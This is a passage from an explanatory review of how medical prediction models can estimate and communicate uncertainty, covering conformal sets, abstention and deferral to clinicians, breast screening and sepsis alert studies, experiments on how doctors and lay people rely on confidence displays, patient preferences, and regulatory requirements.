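In the example, each younger patient gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and each older patient gets 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The analysts sort the scores as usual, but add up weights instead of counting patients. The cut-off is the score at which the running total reaches 90% of the total weight, which includes the new patient's weight. This restores 90% average coverage at the second hospital, but with less precision, because the 1,000 weighted patients provide only about as much information as 308 unweighted ones.

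The method assumes covariate shift, in which patients with the same record have the same risk at both hospitals, so it would probably have failed for the Austrian patients with head injuries, for whom unreactive pupils were a worse sign than in the CRASH data. It also requires the old hospital to have treated some patients of every kind that the new one treats. For a kind of patient the old hospital never treated, the weight is infinite and the set has to include every outcome, which at least doesn't overstate what is known.

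Analysts also need the weights, which they usually estimate by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' records apart. This requires records from the new hospital but not outcomes. If the records are as easy to tell apart as those in MIMIC-III and eICU, the classifier will be almost perfect and the weights will be useless.

Label shift, a change only in how common the outcome is, is easier to handle. Calibrating each class separately maintains the coverage for each outcome, however common it is. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* describes a model that predicts sepsis deaths, uses this approach, and was also tested on an external group of patients. Separate calibration would protect the model's coverage if only the death rate changed, but not if a new treatment changed the vital signs of dying patients.

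## What happens when a model may decline to answer?

In selective prediction, a program can withhold its prediction and leave the assessment to a doctor if a patient's record is unlike the training data or the networks in an ensemble give conflicting predictions. Developers rank patients by estimated uncertainty, choose a cut-off, and show predictions only for patients below it. The prostate biopsy system that gave both answers for 22% of biopsies did much the same thing with conformal sets.

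### When withholding is worth the cost

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and withholding an answer costs a fixed amount c, which stands for the doctor's time. At a predicted risk p, the better of the two possible answers is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). The expected cost is therefore lowest if the program withholds its answer whenever

min(p, 1 − p) > c

Under Chow's rule, a program declines to answer when its estimated chance of being wrong exceeds a threshold, c. With c = 0.15, it answers "no event" for risks up to 15% and "event" for risks of 85% or more, and passes everyone in between to a doctor. If c is 0.5 or more, it always answers. The rule needs calibrated risks, because an overconfident model underestimates its chance of being wrong and passes too few patients to a doctor.

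In an invented example, a calibrated model gives 500 of 1,000 patients a risk of 2%, 200 a risk of 10%, 100 a risk of 30%, 50 a risk of 50%, 100 a risk of 80% and 50 a risk of 96%.

| Risks withheld | Patients still scored | Errors among them | Error rate | Total cost if c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 107 | 10.7% | 107 |
| 50% | 950 | 82 | 8.6% | 89.5 |
| 30% and 50% | 850 | 52 | 6.1% | 74.5 |
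| 30%, 50% and 80% | 750 | 32 | 4.3% | 69.5 |
| 10%, 30%, 50% and 80% | 550 | 12 | 2.2% | 79.5 |

Researchers usually plot the error rate against coverage, the share of patients still scored. (This is unrelated to the coverage of a conformal set.) Here the error rate keeps falling as the program withholds more scores, so the curve alone can't show where to stop. The best place to stop is where the total cost is lowest, which is at 750 patients scored, as Chow's rule implies.

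The two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. For ovarian tumours, a 10% risk threshold for surgery treats a missed cancer as nine times as harmful as an unnecessary operation. If p is the risk of cancer and an unnecessary operation has a harm of 1, the expected harm is 9p without surgery and 1 − p with it. If withholding an answer has a harm of 0.5, the program should do so when both values exceed 0.5, which means for risks between 5.6% and 50%. Many studies instead withhold the answers with the highest entropy, which peaks at a risk of 50%. That rule would withhold an answer for a woman at 55%, who should clearly have surgery by the 10% threshold, before a woman at 8%, whose risk is close to it.

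### What the doctor has to add

In the example, withholding 250 predictions cut the error rate from 10.7% among all patients to 4.3% among those who still received a prediction. But the model was wrong about 75 of the 250 withheld cases, or 30%, so whether patients as a whole benefit depends on how often doctors get those cases wrong. If doctors also get 30% wrong, the total number of errors stays at 107. It falls to 82 if they get 20% wrong and rises to 132 if they get 40% wrong.

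Doctors can do better than the model only if they have information it lacks, perhaps from examining the patient or ordering another test. If the true risk of death is 50% given everything anyone knows, nobody can predict the outcome better than a coin toss, so passing the case to a doctor takes time without improving the prediction.

Chow's rule doesn't account for any of this, because it applies the same penalty to every patient handed back. Learned deferral also estimates how well the clinician does on such cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system of this kind built at Google. CoDoC works with any existing diagnostic AI without retraining it. It learns from the AI's score z, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in each past case.

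Suppose the AI would call a mammogram with score z clear. Deferring to a radiologist then changes the result only for women whom the radiologist would recall for more tests. The gain from deferring is

G(z) = λ × a − (1 − λ) × b

where a is the share of all women with cancer who have that score and whom the radiologist would recall, and b is the same share for women without cancer. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much catching cancers matters compared with avoiding false alarms. If a is 3% and b is 0.4%, deferring is worthwhile with λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.1 the gain is slightly negative, so the AI's answer stands. A mirror-image formula covers scans that the AI would call suspicious.

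With few cancers to learn from, a and b are noisy, so CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. In tests, smoothing worked better than searching for the best cut-offs when there were fewer than 1,000 past cases, and about equally well with large datasets.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a 2025 study of liver scarring, reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the network was better at diagnosing early disease. A system that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

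### Breast screening in practice

The best evidence comes from breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram in much of Europe. But none of the screening studies compared an AI that could abstain with the same AI made to answer every time, so their results reflect the whole screening workflow and can't isolate the effect of abstaining.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, so it never decided alone. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports that over two years, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had an interval cancer (one diagnosed between screenings),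 compared with 1.76 in the control group. With about 50,000 women per group, that is roughly 78 cancers against 88, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial is reassuring about using AI to choose how many radiologists read each scan, but it provides little evidence about letting AI decide without a radiologist.

In a Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), AI alone cleared the scans it rated low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The trial applied this strategy and ordinary double reading to the same 31,301 women. The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate by 14.8%, too much to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. Allegretto reports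 in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which is about seven more recalls for each extra cancer found.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany in a study called PRAIM. The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and gave no opinion on the other 42%. Radiologists still read every scan, and the suspicious tag appeared only after a radiologist had called the scan clear, to prompt a second look.

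Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when using AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and radiologists found 20 cancers among scans that the AI had tagged as normal.

These rates depend heavily on statistical adjustment, because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the normal-tagged scans with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more suspicious scans in the control group. Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recall was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The result held under several other methods of adjustment, but a randomized trial would not have needed such adjustment. More than half of the extra cancers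 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that might never have harmed some of the women.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recall 15% lower. This calculation leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which will appear only in later follow-up. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. The Spanish trial is newer, but because of its extra recalls, that conclusion still holds for now.

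### A sepsis alert that can abstain

COMPOSER is a deep network that predicts sepsis in emergency departments and intensive care. Before it calculates a risk score, a conformal test compares the patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. The program labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no score if the data don't resemble either group closely enough, perhaps because many values are missing or someone entered one wrongly.

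*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) tested COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction program that can decline to answer, on the records of 515,720 patients. The program withheld about 20% of its predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. In intensive care at a hospital that had not supplied training data, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler network that always answered. In a 20-bed unit, this would reduce false alarms from about six an hour to about one. The two networks also differed in other ways, which may account for some of the reduction.

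An indeterminate result counts as no alarm, so staff could mistake it for a low risk. Shashikumar and colleagues say it isn't obvious how staff should treat these patients differently, and suggest ordering more laboratory tests for some of them. In the typical group of patients, though, the program withheld every prediction in the period before sepsis for only 1.1% of those who developed it.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) then measured what happened when two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER to alert nurses. It compared 5,065 patients with sepsis treated before the change with 1,152 treated in the five months after it.

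| | Before | Expected after, without COMPOSER | Actual after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients given the full recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The reported benefit is 1.9 percentage points, or about 22 lives. Only 0.8 points of it is an observed fall in deaths, which chance could easily explain in groups of this size. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical model's estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen. The fall was significant at one hospital but not at the other. Recorded sepsis also rose after the change, from 7.2 patients a day to 7.9. If alerts led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate would fall even if they saved no one, although patients were about equally ill at diagnosis in both periods.

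The increase in recommended care makes a real benefit plausible. Nurses each got fewer than two alerts per month and answered over half by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. Patients whose nurses gave that answer received antibiotics sooner. But the study tested the whole alert system, so it can't show how much abstention contributed. It also didn't examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

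*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a step that COMPOSER's developers later added for some uncertain cases. When a patient's COMPOSER score falls in an uncertain range, the case goes to a language model, which evaluates 19 possible diagnoses before any alert is sent. A model that abstains can therefore refer a case to another program as well as to a doctor.

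### Tests on past records

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, developed PRAIM's approach on old mammograms. A Dutch study led by Sarah Verboom, described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), went further and let AI both clear and recall women when it was certain. The researchers used half of 41,469 examinations from Utrecht to set the cut-offs and the other half for testing.

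The AI classified 38% of examinations without a radiologist. The detection rate was 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and the recall rate was also nearly unchanged. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on examinations where its uncertainty was low and 0.87 on the rest, so its uncertainty measure identified harder cases. Because radiologists handled those cases as before, the AI reduced their workload but did not improve accuracy. In practice, no radiologist would have seen the scans of 19% of the women recalled.

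CoDoC improved accuracy in some tests. Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to the mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer diagnosed within 39 months. With double reading as the fallback, CoDoC matched the detection rate of double reading alone and reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000. Readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. However, the radiologists' opinions came from ordinary screening, and radiologists might read differently if they saw only the difficult scans.

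CoDoC was less successful in screening for tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues combined five commercial AI tools with radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from Bangladesh. Deferral reduced false alarms for three of the tools but didn't help the two most accurate ones. To test whether a better deferral rule would help those two, they let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test patients, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even then, it hardly improved on either tool alone. The best tool caught 92.8% of cases and correctly cleared 69.1% of people without the disease, compared with 89.4% and 62.4% for the radiologists. With a gap that large, the radiologists may not be more accurate than the tool in any range of scores.

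CLL-TIM predicts whether people newly diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia will have a serious infection or need treatment within two years. It combines 28 tree-based and linear models, not deep networks, and measures confidence by how closely the 28 models agree. *Machine learning can identify newly diagnosed patients with CLL at high risk* (Agius, Brieghel and colleagues, 2020) tested it on 646 Danish patients. Among the 261 with high-confidence predictions, patients classified as high-risk had these events at 7.3 times the rate of those classified as low-risk. Among the other 385, the ratio was 2.1.

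Part of that contrast would appear with any ensemble, because its members' predictions tend to agree most for patients at very high or very low risk, and comparing those two groups gives a large ratio. Abstention still suited CLL-TIM, because its developers built it to choose high-risk patients for a trial of early treatment, and patients with uncertain predictions could continue with the usual monitoring.

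### A higher average for fewer patients

In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how abstention affects net benefit. Their Bayesian network uses CT scans and the planned radiation dose to predict which lung cancer patients will develop radiation pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lungs. They recalculated net benefit after leaving out the quarter of patients with the most uncertain predictions, and again after leaving out the most uncertain third. In both of the study's patient groups, net benefit was higher among the remaining patients than among all patients.

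When a model declines to answer for some patients, the average net benefit can rise among the rest but fall across all patients. Suppose it is 0.10 per patient with everyone included and 0.12 after leaving out a quarter. If doctors achieve no benefit for the patients handed back, 0.12 comes to only 0.09 when spread over all the original patients. The average among the remaining patients would have to rise by a third, to 0.133, to match the original 0.10.

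With a well-calibrated model, leaving patients out can't by itself raise the total net benefit, because each patient above the treatment threshold adds a positive amount and each untreated patient below it adds zero. Abstaining can raise it only if the model's risks are wrong for the patients left out, or if a doctor can find out more about them.

Uncertainty in this study was highest for risks near 50%, so the rule mostly removed patients with mid-range risks. One patient who later developed pneumonitis had a predicted risk of 14% before treatment, with less uncertainty than two other patients whose risks were close to 50%. Adding a scan taken after treatment raised that patient's predicted risk to 94%. A rule that withholds predictions near 50% would be more likely to report this patient's reassuring 14% than the other two patients' risks.

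### The patients who are handed back

Human review may not improve the difficult cases. Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, had a program divide 20 people's overnight recordings into stages of sleep and flag the uncertain stretches for an expert. They measured agreement with a full expert reading by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They calculated the main reported gain of 0.28 as if the reviewer always gave the same answer as the full reading. With real reviewers, average kappa went from 0.55 to 0.54. It rose to 0.64 when they limited the review to distinctions that matter clinically. Experts often disagree about the same stretches that the program flags as uncertain.

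Recordings from the sickest people needed the most review. The program flagged 18% to 38% of the recording in people with fewer than five breathing interruptions an hour, and 48% to 81% in those with more than 30. A clinic that mainly sees severe sleep apnoea would therefore save much less time than the average across all patients.

Staff also need longer for each difficult case. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, so removing the 59% of scans tagged normal in the AI group would save about 46% of the reading time. The workload can also change unexpectedly. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 British screening sites ran Google's mammography AI alongside normal care, the patients or images differed enough from earlier data that the cut-offs needed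 recalibrating. With fixed cut-offs, such a shift could suddenly send radiologists many more scans, or too few.

A model may defer to clinicians more often for some groups of patients than for others. In the Dutch study, the AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. This does them no harm if two radiologists still read their scans, but it could if a shortage of radiologists made them wait longer. Deferral can also protect a group. CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI raised more false alarms than radiologists did, although it hadn't been given their ages. This recovered much of the lost accuracy for these women, but didn't make the combined system better than the radiologist.

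The greater danger is that withholding uncertain predictions can lower accuracy for patients about whom the model is often confidently wrong. Suppose a network has learned to recognize a collapsed lung partly from the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Of 100 patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, it classifies 40 correctly and 60 incorrectly, with high confidence in most of the errors. If the program withholds the less certain half of these predictions, 15 correct and 35 incorrect ones might remain, lowering accuracy from 40% to 30%. Accuracy among other patients could rise from 90% to 97% at the same time, so overall accuracy could improve.

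In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that abstention raised average accuracy across five collections of images and text, but often widened the gaps between groups and lowered accuracy for some groups. Shortcuts like the chest drain made the problem worse. When the researchers first trained the models to be about equally accurate across groups, abstention improved accuracy for every group. A hospital therefore needs to check each group's accuracy before it lets a model abstain, and then count the errors among all patients, including those handed back to clinicians.

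## Do clinicians and patients decide better when they see the uncertainty?

Even a correct estimate of uncertainty helps patients only if people use it well. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw advice for doctors from an experiment with 272 people. Telling participants an AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them how accurate it had been on similar past cases did. But the participants were apparently not doctors. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with the later paper, describes what seems to be the same experiment, with the same number of participants. They were American adults, recruited online and asked to guess people's incomes.

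### Experiments with lay volunteers

Each participant read facts about 40 Californians, such as their age, education and working hours, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked without AI. The other four groups saw the predictions of a random forest that classified 32 of the 40 people correctly, and three of these groups also saw information about its reliability.

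| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The researchers calculated the accuracy for similar people by training a decision tree to predict where the AI makes mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw the share of each group that the AI had classified correctly.

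Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The ordinary confidence score did at least as well as the figure for similar people, a result the 2026 paper's abstract omits. Compared with the AI's answer alone, the figure for similar people raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Gurney and colleagues also write that this figure was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 results support that only in comparison with confidence scores. For four of the AI's eight errors, the researchers chose cases in which both the figure for similar people and the confidence score wrongly suggested that the AI was reliable. In those cases, the odds that participants followed the AI were 1.9 times as high with the figure as with the answer alone, and 2.8 times as high with the confidence score. The difference between the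 figure and the score was not significant. For the other four errors, both correctly suggested doubt, and the odds fell by 45% with the figure and 39% with the score.

Participants therefore used the information, but it helped them only when it was right, so an overconfident network would mislead them more often. They also learned after every guess whether they had been correct, which probably taught them how much to trust the display, but a doctor who sees a 12% risk of death within a year gets no such feedback.

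Confidence scores don't help in every task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with visual puzzles in which an AI's answers raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding the AI's probabilities did not raise accuracy significantly further.

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 people with no training in skin cancer diagnosis to judge 15 photographs of moles and melanomas, first alone and then with a neural network's advice. Average accuracy rose from 53% to 67%, but the network alone scored 80%. Participants saw either no confidence score or the network's confidence as a raw percentage, a recalibrated percentage, or a recalibrated frequency out of 100.

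Only the participants who saw frequencies were more likely to switch to the network's answer when its confidence was higher. But with every format, people still sometimes gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. They did so in 12 of 21 cases with frequencies and in 8 of 18 cases with no confidence shown.

The unusual wording makes it hard to attribute the result to the frequency format itself. For a confidence of 72%, participants read that in 100 similar samples the AI would call 72 benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. A calibrated confidence of 72% means that about 72 of 100 such moles are benign. The 51 is roughly the confidence multiplied by itself, so it drops faster than the confidence does. When the confidence falls from 72% to 60%, this number falls from 51 to 36. Participants may have reacted to that exaggerated drop. Only about 12 people saw each format, so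 the experiment needs repeating with a simpler sentence.

### Sets of possible answers

A conformal prediction set lists more answers when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such sets in a preregistered trial with 450 lay participants. Each participant named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, named the emotions in online comments, or classified names in sentences. They got either no help, a list of the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. The researchers matched the two types of list so that both contained the right answer about equally often.

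In all three tasks, participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists of three answers. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. Part of the advantage is that the conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and many contained only one. With a version that produced longer sets, accuracy in the emotion task was 56.9%.

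In two of the three tasks, however, participants would have done better by always accepting the model's top answer, which was correct 67.2% of the time in the emotion task. The trial also had no group that saw the top answer with its probability, so it can't show whether sets are more useful than confidence scores.

There are reasons to doubt that conformal prediction sets help clinicians decide better. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a set is not well defined. A doctor can compare a calibrated risk with a treatment threshold, but a set of three diagnoses doesn't show how likely each one is. Sets can also contain answers that an expert would dismiss. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with labels from several experts. The sets reliably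 contained the true class but often added unlikely ones.

The lay trial is most relevant to diagnoses with many possible answers, since a set of possible answers adds little to the predicted risk of a yes-or-no outcome such as death in hospital.

### Experiments with clinicians

Some doctors complain that AI doesn't report how uncertain its predictions are. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* objected that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". It is harder to show that doctors decide better when they can see the uncertainty.

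*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 228 critical-care physicians in the United States. Each physician chose treatments for up to six invented sepsis patients, combining fluids with drugs that raise blood pressure. A deep learning model estimated the risk of death under each treatment. The researchers used difficult cases, in which the model tends to give worse advice. Five sepsis experts rated every possible choice beforehand.

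| Advice shown | Best choices | Best choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three advice formats differed significantly from no advice, although a single recommendation was significantly better than a list of options to avoid. Doctors given a single recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as one with a little more or less fluid, and those choices were far more often among the best than choices further from the recommendation.

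The lists of options were meant to leave doctors more room for their own judgement, but they didn't improve decisions. One doctor found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Unlike conformal sets, these lists had no guaranteed coverage. Still, a list that helps a volunteer name an object may not help a doctor who has to choose one treatment.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested confidence scores by asking 28 American clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. When the AI gave its top answer a probability below 90%, the clinicians sensibly trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no probability.

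The researchers also report that probabilities of 90% or more lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which they attribute to overreliance. This finding may rest on a misprint. The paper gives a p-value of 0.020 for that small drop, but 0.675 for a drop of 8.7 points when the AI's confidence was low. Swapping the two p-values would make the margins of error for high and low confidence nearly equal, as they are for every other outcome in the study. The significant drop would then be the one for low-confidence images, which were probably just harder. All the clinicians also saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

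*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a test in which five medical experts saw a network's classifications of blood cells with an uncertainty score for each. When the network was wrong, the experts agreed with it in 12 of 30 answers. But half of those 30 answers concerned errors that the researchers had picked because the score was falsely reassuring. The test also had no comparison without scores, so it doesn't show whether seeing the uncertainty improved the experts' decisions.

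In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a network's outlines of diseased areas on MRI scans. When they also had information about the network's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are an improvement only if the outlines deserved more trust, and neither figure measures that.

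Doctors can also trust an AI too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that when dermatologists were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases, missing 1,245 chances to correct a mistake. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their correct answer in 82 of 569 cases. For such doctors, a display that only makes them more cautious about the AI's advice could do more harm than good. But the junior residents misled by false risk estimates in the breast imaging experiment might need that caution.

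Telling doctors how well an AI performs doesn't necessarily win their trust. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* cites an experiment on sore throats in which the AI's advice was always correct. Average trust was 4.65 for the AI, shown alongside its performance figures, and 4.95 for the Centor score, a familiar checklist.

### What patients want to know

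The patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain the predictions about them were. A member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a cancer that usually starts in bone, recalled a consultant telling the family that the patient had a "70% chance of survival", and now wonders how reliable that figure was. The member said that an interval might have led to different treatment and would have helped the family weigh the benefits of treatment against its side effects. If the figure had come from only 20 similar patients, of whom 14 survived, the 95% interval would have run from about 48% to 85%.

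The same member called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware that predictions are uncertain, but accepted that some would rather not know. Some may also have only one treatment available, so the interval can't change the decision. These groups show what some well-informed patients and relatives want, but not how patients in general would react to an interval.

The group behind the International Patient Decision Aid Standards, which cover leaflets and tools that help patients choose a treatment, recommends caution about showing patients how uncertain a risk estimate is. According to Riley and colleagues, the group warns that uncertainty about a risk may be "psychologically aversive and difficult to understand". Others fear that showing it could make patients anxious and reduce their trust in doctors. Riley and colleagues think it could also have the opposite effect, because a patient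 who learns that a prediction is precise and well calibrated may trust it more and worry less.

The evidence is too mixed to settle this. *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians' communication of uncertainty* (Medendorp, Stiggelbout and colleagues, 2021) found 47 publications with advice on how to discuss uncertainty with patients, but only 23 based that advice on empirical findings. Studies gave conflicting results on whether patients are less satisfied when a doctor expresses uncertainty.

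The way doctors express doubt may explain some of these contradictions. In one study that Medendorp and colleagues cite, saying "I don't know" lowered patients' confidence, while looking something up or asking a colleague did no harm and sometimes increased trust. In another, uncertainty reduced satisfaction mainly when doctors did nothing to help patients cope with it. Most of this research is about conversations in which doctors express their own doubts, and the review excluded publications that dealt only with risk figures, so it is indirect evidence of how patients would react to an interval from a model.

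Patients can also draw different conclusions from the same interval. Riley and colleagues describe a man with an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, he may decide that even 10% is too low to justify a biopsy. A healthy man of 40 might worry about the 10% and ask for more tests.

### Intervals, frequencies, words and colours

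The table shows four ways to present the CRASH calculator's result for the 54-year-old with a head injury, whose risk of death or severe disability was 0.59.

| Format | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | "59%, with a plausible range of 48% to 69%" | Adds a second kind of uncertainty |
| Frequency | "Between 48 and 69 of 100 people like you would do badly" | Easy to mistake for ordinary chance |
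| Words | "The risk is high, and we are fairly sure of that" | Doesn't show how wide the range is |
| Colour flag | An amber mark next to "59%" | Could seem to describe the risk itself |

Intervals contain the most information, and some clinicians see a use for them. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) reports clinicians' comments on graphs with conformal intervals. One thought the intervals could help in deciding whether to order a urine test. Another would have been more inclined to use the tool if the intervals had been narrower. The clinicians only gave opinions, so this doesn't show that intervals would improve their decisions.

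Frequencies are a common way to explain a single risk. Riley and colleagues suggest telling a patient with a 30% risk of death that, of 100 people with the same characteristics, 70 would be alive after five years and 30 would not. A range of frequencies is harder to understand. Even if the 54-year-old's risk were known to be exactly 59%, the number with a bad outcome in a particular group of 100 would usually fall between 49 and 69 by chance. That is almost the same as the calculator's range of 48 to 69. Without an explanation, a patient who hears "between 48 and 69" can't tell whether the range describes this chance variation or uncertainty about the risk itself.

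Words are easier to use in conversation, but the advice about them conflicts. An opinion article in the review by Medendorp and colleagues recommends combining ranges with verbal estimates, because a single number looks too precise. An experiment with parents of sick children supported implicit wording, such as "the most likely diagnosis", over openly admitting uncertainty. Implicit wording may protect trust because some parents don't notice the doubt, which would be a poor reason to choose it if they have a decision to make.

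A colour flag needs a cut-off between "certain" and "uncertain", and that cut-off should depend on the treatment threshold. An interval from 48% to 69% may need no warning if treatment starts at 10%, but it needs one if treatment starts at 60%. Colour can also mark the part of an image that makes a network uncertain. The five experts in the blood cell study saw images highlighted this way after they had seen the uncertainty scores. The highlights increased their confidence in correct classifications and reduced it in wrong ones with high uncertainty scores. The effect was mixed for wrong classifications with low scores.

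### What the rules require

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on prediction models, recommends reporting a model's performance with confidence intervals. Those intervals show how precisely researchers have estimated the model's AUC or calibration across a group of patients. The checklist doesn't require an interval for each patient's risk.

Users usually can't calculate the uncertainty in a risk score themselves, because most published models come with only the formula or a web tool. Riley and colleagues want developers to also publish the bootstrap models, the statistical uncertainty in the model's weights, or the original data with the code.

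Without these, a hospital can test the model on its own patients and attach a range to each level of predicted risk. In one test of a breast cancer model, the actual risk for patients with a predicted risk of 80% was between 78% and 100%. But all patients with the same predicted risk get the same range, including those with unusual records.

Regulators also concentrate on a device's overall performance. The US Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers tell users about a device's performance and limitations. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers of diagnostic devices to state the limits of the devices' accuracy. The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act adds that instructions for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must state the systems' accuracy and, where applicable, help users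 interpret the output.

None of these texts requires a device to show how uncertain each patient's risk is. A manufacturer could largely satisfy them by reporting overall accuracy, but that information made no measurable difference to the people guessing incomes.
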